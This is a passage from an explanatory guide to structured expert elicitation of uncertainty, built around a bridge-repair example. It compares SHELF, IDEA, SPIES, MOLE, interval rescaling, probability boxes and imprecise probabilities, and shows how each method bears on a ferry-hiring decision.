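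The plausible limits don't count as data points, but they help determine which curves are available. According to the SHELF software guide, without any limits the software fits only the normal curve and the Student-t, which has a similar shape but heavier tails. Adding a lower limit allows the lognormal and gamma families, and adding an upper limit as well allows the beta, which stays between the two limits. In the guide's example, experts judge what percentage of voters will choose a candidate in a leadership election. They give a 25% probability to a vote share below 25%, while the fitted beta curve gives 28.3%. A curve with two adjustable parameters usually can't pass through three points exactly, so someone has to decide whether the gap matters.

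### How the engineer revises

The facilitator tells the expert that the curve gives a one-in-twenty chance that the bridge reopens within 20 weeks and a one-in-twenty chance that it stays closed for more than 82, then asks whether she believes that. Dstl would also ask her to explain why the repair is unlikely to be that short or that long. If she accepts both probabilities, the facilitator keeps the curve.

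Suppose she accepts the 82 but not the 20, because the steel alone takes 18 weeks to arrive. She might raise her lower quartile from 30 to 33. The refitted lognormal has its 5th percentile at 22 weeks, up only slightly from 20, and its 95th at 76, down from 82. The upper end falls even though she has learned nothing new about long repairs, because the curve has only two adjustable parameters, location and spread, so pulling in one end pulls in the other.

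It would be better to keep her quartiles and start the lognormal at 15 weeks, her lower plausible limit, which gives 23 and 94. The facilitator then has to ask her about the 94, since she has only agreed to 82. They keep changing the judgements or the family of curves until she accepts the result. If she is the city's only expert, this curve is the final result of the elicitation. In a group session, the individual curves only have to be good enough to start the discussion.

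### The rational impartial observer

Suppose a bridge inspector and a contractor's planner have answered the same questions as the engineer. Three experts are fewer than O'Hagan advises, but they keep the arithmetic short. The inspector gave quartiles of 32, 44 and 60 weeks, and the planner gave 46, 62 and 84. The facilitator reveals all the judgements and asks the experts to explain them, referring to the dossier where they can. For example, the planner may know that the steel supplier has a long queue, and the inspector may have reasons to think the foundations are sound.

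The facilitator lets the discussion run while it produces new ideas and stops it when people begin to repeat themselves. She draws out the quiet members and has to remember that an argument doesn't get stronger just because two people make it. She also writes the main points on a whiteboard, and the experts confirm that her summary is fair.

After that, the group produces one distribution, but its members do not have to agree. O'Hagan thinks that experts will inevitably still disagree after the discussion, and that a forced consensus would have no clear meaning. The facilitator instead asks them what a rational impartial observer, known as RIO, might reasonably believe after seeing their judgements and listening to their discussion. RIO would not agree entirely with any expert but would see some merit in every view, and would give more weight to the more persuasive arguments. O'Hagan also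 asks whose beliefs a combined distribution represents. He argues that a calculated average of several experts' curves represents nobody's beliefs, whereas this distribution represents RIO's, at least notionally.

The group now usually judges the probabilities of given values. If the facilitator asked for RIO's median, the experts would probably look at their own medians (40, 44 and 62) and negotiate a number in between. She instead picks three durations, chosen so that she expects about 20% to 30% below the lowest, 40% or 60% below the middle one and 20% to 30% above the highest. She avoids a middle value near 50%, because 50% is an easy answer to give without thinking. For the bridge she might choose 35, 52 and 70 weeks, and the group might agree that RIO would put 25% below 35, 60% below 52 and 20% above 70. A lognormal fitted to these answers has a median of 47 weeks and gives 26%, 59%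 and 19%. Its 5th and 95th percentiles are 22 and 99 weeks, which she reads back to the group as she did to the engineer.

The facilitator also compares the group's answers with the experts' private ones. If the group is more certain than the spread of individual judgements suggests, and nothing in the discussion explains why, the experts may have talked themselves into agreement, and she should challenge them.

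In O'Hagan's experience, experts have never failed to agree, and his article describes no fallback. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, describe the observer as the fallback, which the facilitator brings in when consensus doesn't come naturally. If the experts still disagreed, an organiser could use the software to calculate a linear pool, a weighted average of the individual distributions, and report it as an average. O'Hagan's record is impressive, but it comes from one facilitator using a method he helped to invent. Experts can also agree more easily on what a fair-minded observer would think than on the answer, so his record is not evidence that the distributions are accurate or better than a plain average.

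### The Horizon 2035 workshop

O'Hagan's worked example is a one-day meeting he facilitated in July 2014 for Horizon 2035, a project that advised the British government on future demand for health services. He changed some details for publication. One aim was to estimate how many long-term physical conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. The five experts were a statistician, an epidemiologist, a director of public health, a health policy analyst and a National Health Service officer for the allied health professions.

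That number depends on the rate of such conditions per thousand people in 2012, the change in the rate by 2035, and the population in 2035. Good data existed for the first and the last, so the experts judged only the percentage change in the rate. O'Hagan calls this kind of splitting "elaboration", and he regards the three parts as independent.

Training, a practice elicitation and the review of the dossier took the whole morning, and work on this quantity began at 14:15. The experts privately gave limits, medians and quartiles, and their curves differed widely. After a fairly short discussion, they gave RIO's probabilities for three values, including a 20% chance that the rate would rise by more than 4%. Only one of them had privately given that event less than 25%, so the group was more confident than nearly all of its members. O'Hagan questioned the figure and the experts had reasons to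 keep it, but the written record doesn't mention the challenge. He concedes that a reader would rightly wonder whether the judgement was defensible.

The first curve, a Student-t, was symmetrical and did not reflect the skew in the group's judgements. The group settled on a lognormal that started at −2%. O'Hagan pointed out that this made any fall of more than 2% impossible, and the experts accepted that RIO could ignore that possibility. They also judged the change in the rate for people under 18 and for people aged 40 to 65, and the project team interpolated the ages between. A few days later the experts received a questionnaire about alternative scenarios. The case shows how a group reaches a distribution and where a good facilitator can still make mistakes, but nobody can check the distribution against the outcome until 2035.

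### Software and remote sessions in 2026

The main addition in version 4, the current version of the SHELF documents, is the extension method, in which experts judge one quantity conditional on another. The engineer might find 30, 40 and 54 weeks an awkward summary if the time depends on whether the foundations are cracked. She could give one distribution for sound foundations, another for cracked ones, and a probability that they are cracked. The combined distribution can have two peaks, unlike a single lognormal.

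The calculations run in Oakley's *SHELF* (2026), an R package that reached version 1.13.0 in April 2026. Its new app, Oakley's *SHELF Elicitation*, covers the whole protocol from the private judgements to the final report. For the group stage, the app can suggest the three values by drawing them at random from parts of the experts' pooled distribution, though the facilitator may change them. By default, the group answers in steps of 5%, using a display based on the roulette method. The app then plots RIO's distribution against the individual judgements and a linear pool, so the facilitator can see whether the group has become suspiciously certain. It gives the 10th and 90th percentiles as feedback by default, which are 23 and 70 weeks for the engineer's first curve.

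An older web tool, MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool*, needs no installation. The expert drags coloured dividers along a bar until the sections look equally likely, and she can share the session with someone elsewhere. The tool also has a hybrid method, in which she gives her median and then the probabilities of two ranges. The newer SHELF apps are online too, but access to them is time-limited, and SHELF's developers strongly advise running real workshops on an installed copy.

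O'Hagan wrote in 2019 that video-conferencing was a reasonable substitute for meeting in person, although it made it harder to involve every expert fully in the discussion. *Enhancing Expert Elicitation in Health Technology Assessment* describes a later project that adapted SHELF to estimate long-term survival and ran it once online with six experts and once face to face with five others. The organisers found the online workshop as effective as the face-to-face one. That is encouraging, but the two groups had different members, and the true survival figures were not available to check which group's estimates were closer.

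## How do multi-step methods build a range?

Multi-step interval methods ask two to four short questions about each quantity, which the engineer can answer on a form without a facilitator. The elicitor either sets the confidence level in advance or asks her to give a range and then say how sure she is of it.

### Two one-sided questions

The city can ask for each bound separately:

1. Give a number of weeks low enough that you are 90% sure the repair will take longer.
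2. Give a number of weeks high enough that you are 90% sure the repair will take less time.

If the engineer's beliefs follow the lognormal curve that the SHELF facilitator fitted to her quartiles, she will answer 23 and 70. Each answer leaves a 10% chance that the true value lies beyond it, so together they form an 80% range. To get a 90% range, the city has to ask for 95% certainty on each side. Haran's *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates* did this with a question about the temperature in a month's time. The engineer would then answer 20 and 82. If an analyst labels 23 to 70 a 90% range because each question asked for 90% certainty, the engineer will look overprecise when she isn't.

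The psychologists Soll and Klayman used the 90% version in 2004. They thought that separate questions lead people to draw on more evidence, according to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020). The engineer thinks of repairs that went smoothly when asked for a low number, and of storms and late steel when asked for a high one. If she has to give both at once, she may start from 40 weeks and push the two ends out a little.

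Separate questions also fix how much probability lies beyond each end of the range. On the engineer's curve, 23 to 70 weeks and 20 to 63 weeks are both 80% ranges, but the first leaves 10% beyond each end, while the second leaves 5% below and 15% above. If the city asks only for "a range you are 80% sure of", it won't know how the remaining 20% is split.

### Three steps with an assigned level

In the three-step method, the elicitor chooses a confidence level, say 80%, and asks each expert for a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess. The expert sets the limits so as to be 80% sure that the truth lies between them. Because all the experts' ranges are nominally at the same confidence level, an analyst can compare them without adjustment.

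The expert has the difficult task of finding two numbers that match a percentage somebody else picked. O'Hagan's course participants gave much the same journey time for "95%" as for "almost sure", which suggests that people don't do this very precisely. Because of this difficulty, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, compared the method with one that adds a fourth question and doesn't assign a level.

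### The four-step method

Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, give a current version of the four questions for doctors planning clinical trials. Adapted to the bridge, they run:

1. What is the lowest plausible number of weeks?
2. What is the highest plausible number of weeks?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the repair time lies between your lowest and highest values?

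The engineer answers 30, 54, 40 and 50%. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain the wording and order of the questions in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. The word "plausible" discourages useless limits, such as 0 and 1 for a probability. The extremes come before the best estimate, as in SHELF, to prevent anchoring and to make the expert consider how things might turn out differently.

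Mandel and colleagues suggest that an expert who hasn't named a best estimate may start from the ends of the scale and move inwards. However, their experiments gave little support to asking for the bounds first. Hanea and colleagues call the idea that bounds improve the best estimate a sensible intuition that hasn't been tested enough.

The question asking for a best estimate is the least precisely defined of the four. Hemming and colleagues don't define the term, while Jiang and colleagues define it as what the expert thinks would happen on average. On the engineer's curve, the most likely value is 33 weeks, the median is 40 and the average is 44.

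Experts give their confidence last because people seem to be better at judging a range they can see than at producing one for a set confidence level. The engineer only has to say how often a range like 30 to 54 would be right, instead of finding the range that matches 80%. She answered 50%, the lowest confidence the form accepts. This minimum rules out answers that imply the truth is more likely to lie outside the range than inside it, which experts rarely believe, according to Hemming and colleagues. It also means that someone who is only 30% sure of her range has to widen it or overstate her confidence.

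"Plausible" has a looser meaning here than in SHELF. The engineer could give 30 to 54 weeks with a confidence of 50%, or her SHELF limits of 15 and 110 with a confidence of about 98%. The four-step method accepts either answer because the last question establishes how much probability the range contains.

IDEA also has a three-question form for the probability of a single event, such as the bridge reopening before Christmas. Like the three-step method above, it asks for a lowest value, a highest value and a best estimate. It does not ask how confident experts are in their bounds, which would mean asking for the probability of a probability. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, for example, participants gave the three values for the probability that a social science finding would replicate. Hanea and colleagues recommend using only the best estimate in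 later calculations, because the bounds on the probability of a unique event have no clear operational meaning.

### Rescaling to a common level

Since four-step experts choose their own confidence levels, their raw ranges aren't comparable. Suppose the bridge inspector answers 25, 75, 44 and 75%. His range is about twice as wide as the engineer's, but he also claims much more for it. Hemming and colleagues convert every range to the same level, usually 80% or 90%, with a straight-line rule:

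lower = B − (B − L) × (S/C)

upper = B + (U − B) × (S/C)

L, U and B are the expert's lowest, highest and best values, C is her stated confidence and S is the standard level. For the engineer, S/C is 80/50 = 1.6, so

lower = 40 − 10 × 1.6 = 24 weeks and upper = 40 + 14 × 1.6 = 62.4 weeks.

The inspector's range becomes 24 to 77. If a rescaled bound is impossible, the analyst replaces it with the nearest possible value. For example, an expert with the engineer's best estimate and confidence but a lowest value of 10 weeks would have a rescaled lower bound of −8, which the analyst would change to 0.

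The rescaled width is always the original width times S/C, and the best estimate only determines where the range sits. With the same beliefs, the engineer could have taken "best estimate" to mean the most likely duration and said 33, which would have given a range of 28 to 67 weeks, or taken it to mean the average and said 44, which would have given 22 to 60 weeks.

The straight line causes a larger error. The rule gives her an 80% range of 24 to 62 weeks, but her lognormal curve puts it at 23 to 70, and only about 73% of the curve's probability lies within the rule's range. The rule adds the same number of weeks to the range for every percentage point of confidence. On most realistic curves the probability thins out away from the centre, so each further point adds more weeks. Going from a 50% to an 80% range should move her upper bound by 16 weeks, but the rule moves it by 8. On a normal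 curve the right multiplier would be 1.9, not the rule's 1.6.

With S set to 100%, the rule gives a range of 20 to 68 weeks. It therefore assumes that no repair can take longer than 68 weeks, although the engineer considers 110 weeks plausible.

When an expert states a level above the standard one, the rescaled range is too wide rather than too narrow. The table shows three answers the engineer could honestly give, all based on the same curve and with a best estimate of 40.

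| Range and stated confidence | Range after rescaling to 80% | Probability her curve puts inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 54, 50% | 24 to 62 | 73% |
| 23 to 70, 80% | 23 to 70 | 80% |
| 15 to 110, 98% | 20 to 97 | 93% |

Hemming and colleagues know that the rule is crude. They use it because it is easy to explain and assumes no particular curve, and because, in their experience, fitting a curve makes little difference to the graphs experts see or to the discussion that follows. These are fair reasons to use it for a graph meant to start a discussion, but Hemming and colleagues also tell analysts to process the final answers the same way, so the straight-line bounds can end up in the result the city receives. The simplest precaution is to get experts to state a confidence close to the standard level, where the rule changes the bounds little.

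Experts often ask why they should state a confidence level if the analyst will change it. Hemming and colleagues answer that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found less overconfidence when experts chose the level themselves.

An elicitor can also avoid extrapolating by asking about a series of ranges. Winman, Hansson and Juslin proposed such a procedure in 2004, and *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) describes it. The elicitor sets a target probability, say 80%, and asks the expert how likely the true value is to fall within a given range. If the answer is below the target, the next range is wider, and if it is above, the next range is narrower. The engineer might say 50% for 30 to 54 weeks, 73% for 24 to 62 and 80% for 23 to 70, and the questions would then stop.

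### Two rounds in the IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Its developers refined it in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. For quantities like the repair time, each expert usually answers the four questions twice.

The IDEA protocol starts with a meeting, often a teleconference, at which the team explains the procedure and the experts check that they understand the questions. In Round 1 each expert researches and answers the questions independently, and may consult any source or person except the other participants. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, ran this stage remotely for 76 people, who filled in a PDF form with questions about the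 Great Barrier Reef.

The analyst then looks for slips, such as a lowest value typed into the wrong box or tonnes entered as kilograms, and asks the experts about them. After rescaling the ranges, the analyst draws them on one graph, labelled with code names so that nobody defers to a senior colleague. The engineer would see her own range drawn as 24 to 62 weeks. If she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the repair will take longer than 62 weeks, she should change her answer in the next round.

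In the discussion, the facilitator picks out answers that differ and asks what could make the true value high or low. The experts compare evidence and resolve differences in how they interpret the question, but they don't have to agree. Jiang and colleagues found that 15 minutes of discussion was generally enough for two quantities. In Round 2, each expert privately answers the same questions again, and the analyst combines these final answers mathematically. SHELF has no second private round, so nobody records what each expert thinks after the discussion.

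In one of Hemming and colleagues' examples, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, at Rib Reef. In Round 1, all but one of the experts put it at 0.50 or lower, but the remaining estimate was so high that the group's average was 10.16. Three people revised their answers in Round 2, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. It is unclear whether the discussion was necessary, since the expert with the high estimate might have noticed the problem from the graph alone.

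Organisers disagree about when to hand out background data. Hemming and colleagues prefer to wait until the discussion, because experts may anchor on any number they are shown, even an irrelevant one. Jiang and colleagues, like SHELF's organisers, send a dossier beforehand to save time in a live workshop. If the city's dossier opened with a repair that took 90 weeks, that figure might raise every expert's first answer.

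### SPIES: probabilities for every bin

All the methods so far ask the expert to name the ends of a range. In Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), she never does. She sees the whole scale divided into bins, and for each bin she gives the probability that it contains the true value. The web page won't accept her answers until they add up to 100%. For the bridge, the bins might run from "under 10 weeks" to "110 weeks or more", and the engineer might answer as she did with SHELF's roulette counters:

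| Weeks | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–60 | 60–70 | 70–80 | All other bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0% |

A SHELF facilitator would fit a curve to these numbers and discuss it with her, whereas SPIES software calculates a range directly. It starts from the most probable bin and adds neighbours, the likelier ones first, until another whole bin would exceed the target, then adds the fraction of the next bin needed to reach it. For an 85% range, it starts with 30 to 40 weeks, extends to 20 to 50 (65%) and then to 20 to 60 (80%), and finally adds half of the 60–70 bin, giving 20 to 65 weeks. The same answers also give a 90% range of 20 to 70 weeks without further questions.

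Haran and colleagues expected SPIES to reduce overprecision mainly because the judge has to consider every possible value, including extremes that she might otherwise overlook. She can still give a bin 0%, but she has to decide to do so. The method also uses many small judgements instead of one, and because the probabilities must total 100%, she cannot overstate every one of them.

The software's range isn't always central. Its 80% range for the engineer is 20 to 60 weeks, which leaves 5% of the probability below and 15% above. The interval score rewards honest answers only when those two probabilities are equal, so her score should use the central 80% range calculated from the bins, which is 22.5 to 65 weeks.

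The elicitor also has to choose the bins, and the choice affects the answer. In one of Haran and colleagues' temperature experiments, people with 10 bins gave some probability to about four of them on average, and people with 20 narrower bins to about six. Because the second group used fewer than twice as many bins, their ranges were narrower. The elicitor must also decide how wide to treat open-ended bins. Haran and colleagues treated "110°F or above" as 10 degrees wide when a range included it. The same convention on the bridge form would turn "110 weeks or more" into 110 to 120 weeks, inventing an upper bound.

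### MOLE: which value is closer?

More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE) asks people to compare two numbers instead of giving values or assigning probabilities to bins. In *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)* (Welsh, Lee and Begg, 2008), students saw a screen of circles and two random numbers between 0 and 400, and chose which was closer to the number of circles. They made ten choices for each screen and rated their confidence in each, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty.

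Suppose the engineer works on a scale of 0 to 200 weeks and the program offers her 60 and 160. She picks 60 with 100% confidence. Durations above 110, the midpoint, are closer to 160, so the program rules them out and gives each remaining week a weight of 0.5. Next it offers 30 and 70, whose midpoint is 50. She picks 30 with 70% confidence, so the program rules nothing out. It adds 0.7 to the weight of every week below 50 and 0.3 to every week from 50 to 110, bringing the weights to 1.2 and 0.8. After ten choices the program removes any weight outside the remaining range, subtracts most of the lowest remaining weight from every week in that range and fits a beta curve to the remaining weights.

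In *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* (2018), Welsh and Begg give four reasons for this design. People are better at comparing values than at producing them. Several estimates can be averaged into a better one. Seeing many values prevents anchoring on any one of them. People are often unwilling to exclude values they wouldn't have thought to include. The engineer, for instance, named 54 weeks as her upper value but would not rule out 70.

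When the midpoint is far from the middle of the surviving range, the arithmetic for a single choice doesn't reproduce the probability the expert stated. If the program offers 20 and 40 weeks, the engineer picks 40 with 75% confidence, because she gives a 25% chance to anything under 30 weeks. The program adds 0.75 to each of the 80 weeks above 30 and 0.25 to each of the 30 weeks below. That puts 89% of the added weight above 30 weeks, not 75%. Other choices may offset this error.

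MOLE's range contains every value she never ruled out. Welsh and colleagues assume that she is 100% confident in this range, although nobody asks her, so it is closer to SHELF's plausible limits than to her range of 30 to 54. Its width depends partly on which pairs are drawn at random. If none of the ten pairs has a midpoint between 80 and 110 weeks, she never gets to exclude only the durations above 90, and they stay in her range whether or not she thinks they are possible.

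## How much can be inferred from each kind of answer?

Suppose the city can hire a temporary ferry for 60 weeks, and the owner wants to know now whether to keep the boat free for longer. The city needs to know the probability that the repair will take more than 60 weeks. Most of the formats described so far don't ask the engineer for that number, so an analyst has to derive it from her answers and fill the gaps with assumptions.

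### A range with no stated confidence

If the file contains only [30, 54], the chance of more than 60 weeks depends on how the analyst interprets the bounds. If they are absolute limits, the chance is 0.

If 30 and 54 weeks are the ends of a central 90% range, 5% of the probability lies above 54, and the analyst has to assume a curve to work out how much lies above 60. On a lognormal curve, the logarithms of the two bounds (3.401 and 3.989) are each 1.645 standard deviations from the logarithm of the median. The standard deviation on the log scale is therefore 0.588/(2 × 1.645) = 0.179, and the median is √(30 × 54), or about 40.2 weeks. The logarithm of 60 is 0.399, or 2.23 standard deviations, above that of the median, so the probability above 60 weeks is about 1.3%.

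For a central 50% range, the multiplier is 0.674 instead of 1.645. The standard deviation becomes 0.588/(2 × 0.674) = 0.436, so 60 weeks is 0.92 standard deviations above the median, and the chance of exceeding 60 weeks is 18%. For an 80% range, the same calculation gives a 4% chance.

The same two numbers can imply a risk of 0, 1%, 4% or 18%, depending on how the range is interpreted. The engineer meant a 50% range, and an analyst who took it for a 90% range would understate the risk by a factor of about 14. Treating the bounds as absolute is the worst of these mistakes. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) warns analysts who use minimum and maximum values that the possible range is usually wider than the probable one, and that the most extreme value anyone has seen may be far from the most extreme one possible. The engineer's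 plausible limits, 15 and 110 weeks, are much farther apart than 30 and 54.

### Adding confidence and quantiles

Once the engineer adds that she is 50% sure of her range, the analyst knows that half of her probability lies outside it. The four-step form has no question about how that half divides between short and long repairs, so the chance of more than 60 weeks could be anything up to 50%. Quartiles fix that split, with 25% above 54 weeks, but the chance of more than 60 weeks could still be anywhere from 0, if all of that 25% lies between 54 and 60 weeks, to 25%, if it all lies beyond 60.

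| What the engineer has given | Chance of more than 60 weeks, with no curve assumed |
|---|---|
| 30 and 54 | 0 to 100% |
| 30 and 54, with 50% confidence | 0 to 50% |
| Tertiles of 33, 40 and 48 | 0 to 33% |
| Quartiles of 30, 40 and 54 | 0 to 25% |
| The same quartiles, and a 10% chance of more than 70 | 10 to 25% |
| 20 roulette counters, three of them above 60 | 15% |

The counters give a single figure only because 60 is on the edge of a bin. If the bins were 15 weeks wide, starting at 0, 60 would still be an edge but 70 would not.

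An elicitor who already knows that 60 weeks matters can ask directly for the chance of exceeding it. For the ferry, that one answer is more useful than the three quartiles, though the elicitor's number may act as a hint, as it did in O'Hagan's census questions. The answer is of little use for other thresholds. If the bus company later wants to know the chance of more than 45 weeks, it can infer from an 18% chance of exceeding 60 only that the chance is at least 18%, whereas the quartiles put it between 25% and 50%.

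### How much of the 18% comes from the curve?

The lognormal that the SHELF facilitator fitted to the engineer's quartiles gives an 18% chance of more than 60 weeks. Other curves fitted to the same quartiles give 15% (a normal), 20% (a lognormal starting at 15 weeks) and 22% (a distribution from 15 to 110 weeks that is uniform within each quarter). The engineer has given no reason to prefer one of these, so the analyst can attribute a range of 15% to 22% to her only by assuming something about the shape of her distribution.

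The disagreement gets much larger further into the tail. Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, considered an expert whose quartiles match a standard normal curve and showed that a Student-t curve and a Cauchy curve can have the same three quartiles. A Cauchy curve looks like a normal one in the middle but has very heavy tails. If the logarithm of the repair time followed a Cauchy curve with the engineer's median and roughly her quartiles, the chance of the repair taking more than 60 weeks would be 20%, close to the lognormal's 18%. The chance of it taking more than 110 weeks would be 9%, compared with the lognormal's 1%.

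Extra quantiles add limited information because experts can't state them exactly. Gosling added the 10th and 90th percentiles, then supposed that each stated percentile could be off by 2.5 percentage points and each value by a twentieth of a standard deviation. Almost any symmetric curve with one peak still fitted all five judgements. In the ferry example, a lognormal with a median of 40 weeks gives a 21% chance of more than 60 weeks if the engineer's 54 weeks is really her 72.5th percentile, and a 15% chance if it is her 77.5th.

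Oakley and O'Hagan object that the usual practice forces the expert's beliefs into a convenient family of curves and ignores the many other curves that would have fitted equally well. They propose a nonparametric method, which doesn't commit the expert to a family. Perepolkin, Lindstrom and Sahlin favour quantile-parameterized distributions, whose parameters are the elicited quantiles. Such a curve can match the engineer's three numbers exactly, whereas a least-squares fit only comes close. But it still has to take a particular shape above 54 weeks, which she has not described.

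### Probability boxes

The analyst can keep every distribution that fits the expert's answers instead of choosing one. A probability box, or p-box, bounds this set with two curves that show, for each duration, the lowest and highest probability that the repair is finished within that time.

If the engineer's plausible limits are treated as absolute, the box built from them and the quartiles puts 25% of the probability somewhere between 15 and 30 weeks, 25% between 30 and 40, 25% between 40 and 54, and 25% between 54 and 110. The chance that the repair takes at most 35 weeks is then between 25% and 50%, and the chance that it takes at most 60 is between 75% and 100%. The average is between about 35 weeks, if the probability in each range sits at the lower end, and 58.5, if it sits at the upper end. A city that pays for its ferry by the week therefore needs a further assumption to work out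 its expected bill from quartiles.

Ferson and colleagues, writing for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, collect rules for building a box from other kinds of information. These show how much depends on what an expert means by a "best estimate". Suppose the engineer gives only her limits of 15 and 110 and one middle number:

- If the number is a median of 40, the chance of more than 60 weeks is at most 50%.
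- If it is an average of 44, the chance is at most (44 − 15)/(60 − 15), or 64%. This extreme case has 64% of the probability just past 60 weeks and the rest at 15.
- If it is a most likely value of 33, the chance is at most 65%, provided that her distribution has a single peak.

All three lower limits are 0.

Information about shape can shrink a box considerably. Suppose the engineer agrees that, from 40 weeks onwards, reopening never becomes more likely from one week to the next. The 14 weeks from 40 to 54 share 25%, an average of 1.8% each, so no later week can have more than that. The six weeks from 54 to 60 then hold at most 10.7%, which leaves at least 14.3% beyond 60. The most that can lie beyond 60 is 22.3%, which happens when her top 25% is spread evenly over the 56 weeks from 54 to 110. One plausible assumption about shape therefore narrows the probability of reopening after week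 60 from "0 to 25%" to "14% to 22%", and the engineer can accept or reject that assumption without knowing what a lognormal is.

Roelofs and Roelofs (2013), in *Using Probability Boxes to Model Elicited Information*, present a case study with three uses for probability boxes: quantiles with no assumption about shape, quantiles that conflict with the shape the expert has described, and plain intervals. If the engineer insisted that her uncertainty followed a normal curve, her lower quartile would imply a standard deviation of 14.8 weeks and her upper quartile one of 20.8. A single fitted curve would hide this conflict. An analyst could instead keep every normal curve between the two, with the median at 40 weeks, and report a 9% to 17% chance that the repair takes more than 60 weeks.

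Roelofs and Roelofs point out that analysts often assume that quantities are independent because it makes the mathematics easier, and that p-boxes don't require this assumption. If the foundations and the deck each have a 20% chance of running late, the chance that both do is 4% when the delays are independent, but could be anywhere from 0 to 20% when nobody knows how they are related.

*Reporting uncertainty analysis*, guidance from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), allows conclusions in the form of probability bounds or an approximate probability range, as well as a single probability or a distribution. But an honest box may be too wide to be useful. A box built on stated quartiles also treats them as exact. If Gosling's 2.5 points of imprecision apply to the engineer's upper quartile, "0 to 25%" becomes "0 to 27.5%".

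### When the expert has no single probability

The engineer's box is wide because she wasn't asked enough questions to narrow it. She may hold an exact probability that the repair will pass 60 weeks, which one more question would reveal. Or she may feel only that the chance is more than 10% and less than 25%, with no reason to prefer any figure in between. Statisticians call this an imprecise probability. Ferson and colleagues give a definition from the philosopher and statistician Peter Walley that uses betting prices. If the engineer would pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 when the repair passes 60 weeks, her lower probability is 10%. If she would pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1 when it doesn't, her upper probability is 1 − 0.75, or 25%. The earlier bet used one price for both buying and selling, so it could not represent this gap.

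An expert could simply type 10% and 25% as the ends of her range for a probability, and nearly all studies of such ranges have relied on answers like that. It is harder to reward her for answering honestly. The interval score does this for a range of weeks, but according to Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, statisticians have proved that no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number can be strictly proper for ranges of probability. Ordinary bets don't work either, because people tend to avoid unknown odds, so their bets reflect this caution as well as their beliefs. In an example from the paper, a person values a bet on a yellow chip like a lottery with a 66% chance of winning, and a bet on a green chip, the only other colour, like one with a 26% chance. She may believe that the chance of yellow is between 50% and 90% and be mildly cautious, or believe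 that it is between 65% and 75% and be very cautious.

An elicitor can keep an expert's caution from affecting her range by comparing the event with an urn whose contents are also partly unknown. Suppose an engineer is judging whether a bridge repair will take more than 60 weeks. The urn might hold 100 balls, of which at least 10 are red, at least 75 are blue, and the other 15 could be either. She chooses between winning if the repair takes more than 60 weeks and winning if she draws a red ball. She then chooses between winning if it doesn't and winning if she draws a blue one. The elicitor changes the minimum numbers of red and blue balls until the engineer has no preference in either choice. If that happens with this urn, her range for the probability of a repair that long is 10% to 25%. The method assumes that she is as cautious about urns as about bridges, so her caution affects both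 sides of each comparison equally and cancels out.

Abdellaoui and colleagues tried this on 233 students in Paris, who could each win €20 on one randomly chosen bet. In one experiment, 101 of them judged the chance of drawing a green chip from a bag of 100, after learning the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws. Each student used the betting method for some bags and gave a range on a two-handled slider for others. The table shows the median width of the ranges, in percentage points.

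| Earlier draws | Half were green: bets | Half were green: slider | A quarter were green: bets | A quarter were green: slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| 20 | 48 | 50 | 33 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 27 |

The ranges from the bets narrowed sharply as the evidence grew. The slider ranges narrowed much less, and their median width didn't change at all for bags where half the chips drawn were green. Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that stated ranges are good enough for comparing averages across groups, but may exaggerate imprecision when people have plenty of information. The students earned nothing for accurate slider answers, so the difference may come from effort as much as from the format. Either way, it is a reason not to infer much from the width of a range that someone has stated quickly.

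The other two experiments elicited whole probability boxes. In one, 80 students gave the chances that the minimum temperature on a random winter day was below each of four values, for Paris and for Sydney. In the other, 52 students did the same for marks in two entrance exams they had taken. Across the three experiments, only three students gave exact probabilities for every event used to measure width. Students judging exam marks were less precise about an essay-summary exam, which has a reputation for unpredictable marking, than about mathematics (the median student's average width was 14 points against 9). Those judging temperatures tended to be less precise about Sydney than about Paris, but the difference was not statistically significant.

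### When does extra detail change a decision?

Suppose that extending the ferry service costs the city £300,000 now, and that a repair lasting more than 60 weeks would cost it £1 million if there were no ferry. If the extension prevents the whole loss, it is worth buying when the chance of an overrun is above 30%. The engineer's quartiles imply a chance of 25% or less, so the city can decline the extension. Fitting a curve or eliciting a fourth quantile could not change that decision.

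If the extension costs £50,000, it is worth buying if the probability is above 5%. The quartiles alone don't settle whether it is, but they do when combined with the judgement that there is a 10% chance of more than 70 weeks. If the extension costs £200,000, the threshold is 20%, and the decision depends on the choice of curve. The lognormal starting at zero gives 18%, so the city would decline, while the evenly spread quarters give 22%, so it would buy. The analyst should go back to the engineer instead of trusting either curve. But a mistake this close to the threshold costs little. If the right figure is 22% and the city declines, its expected cost is £220,000 instead of £200,000.

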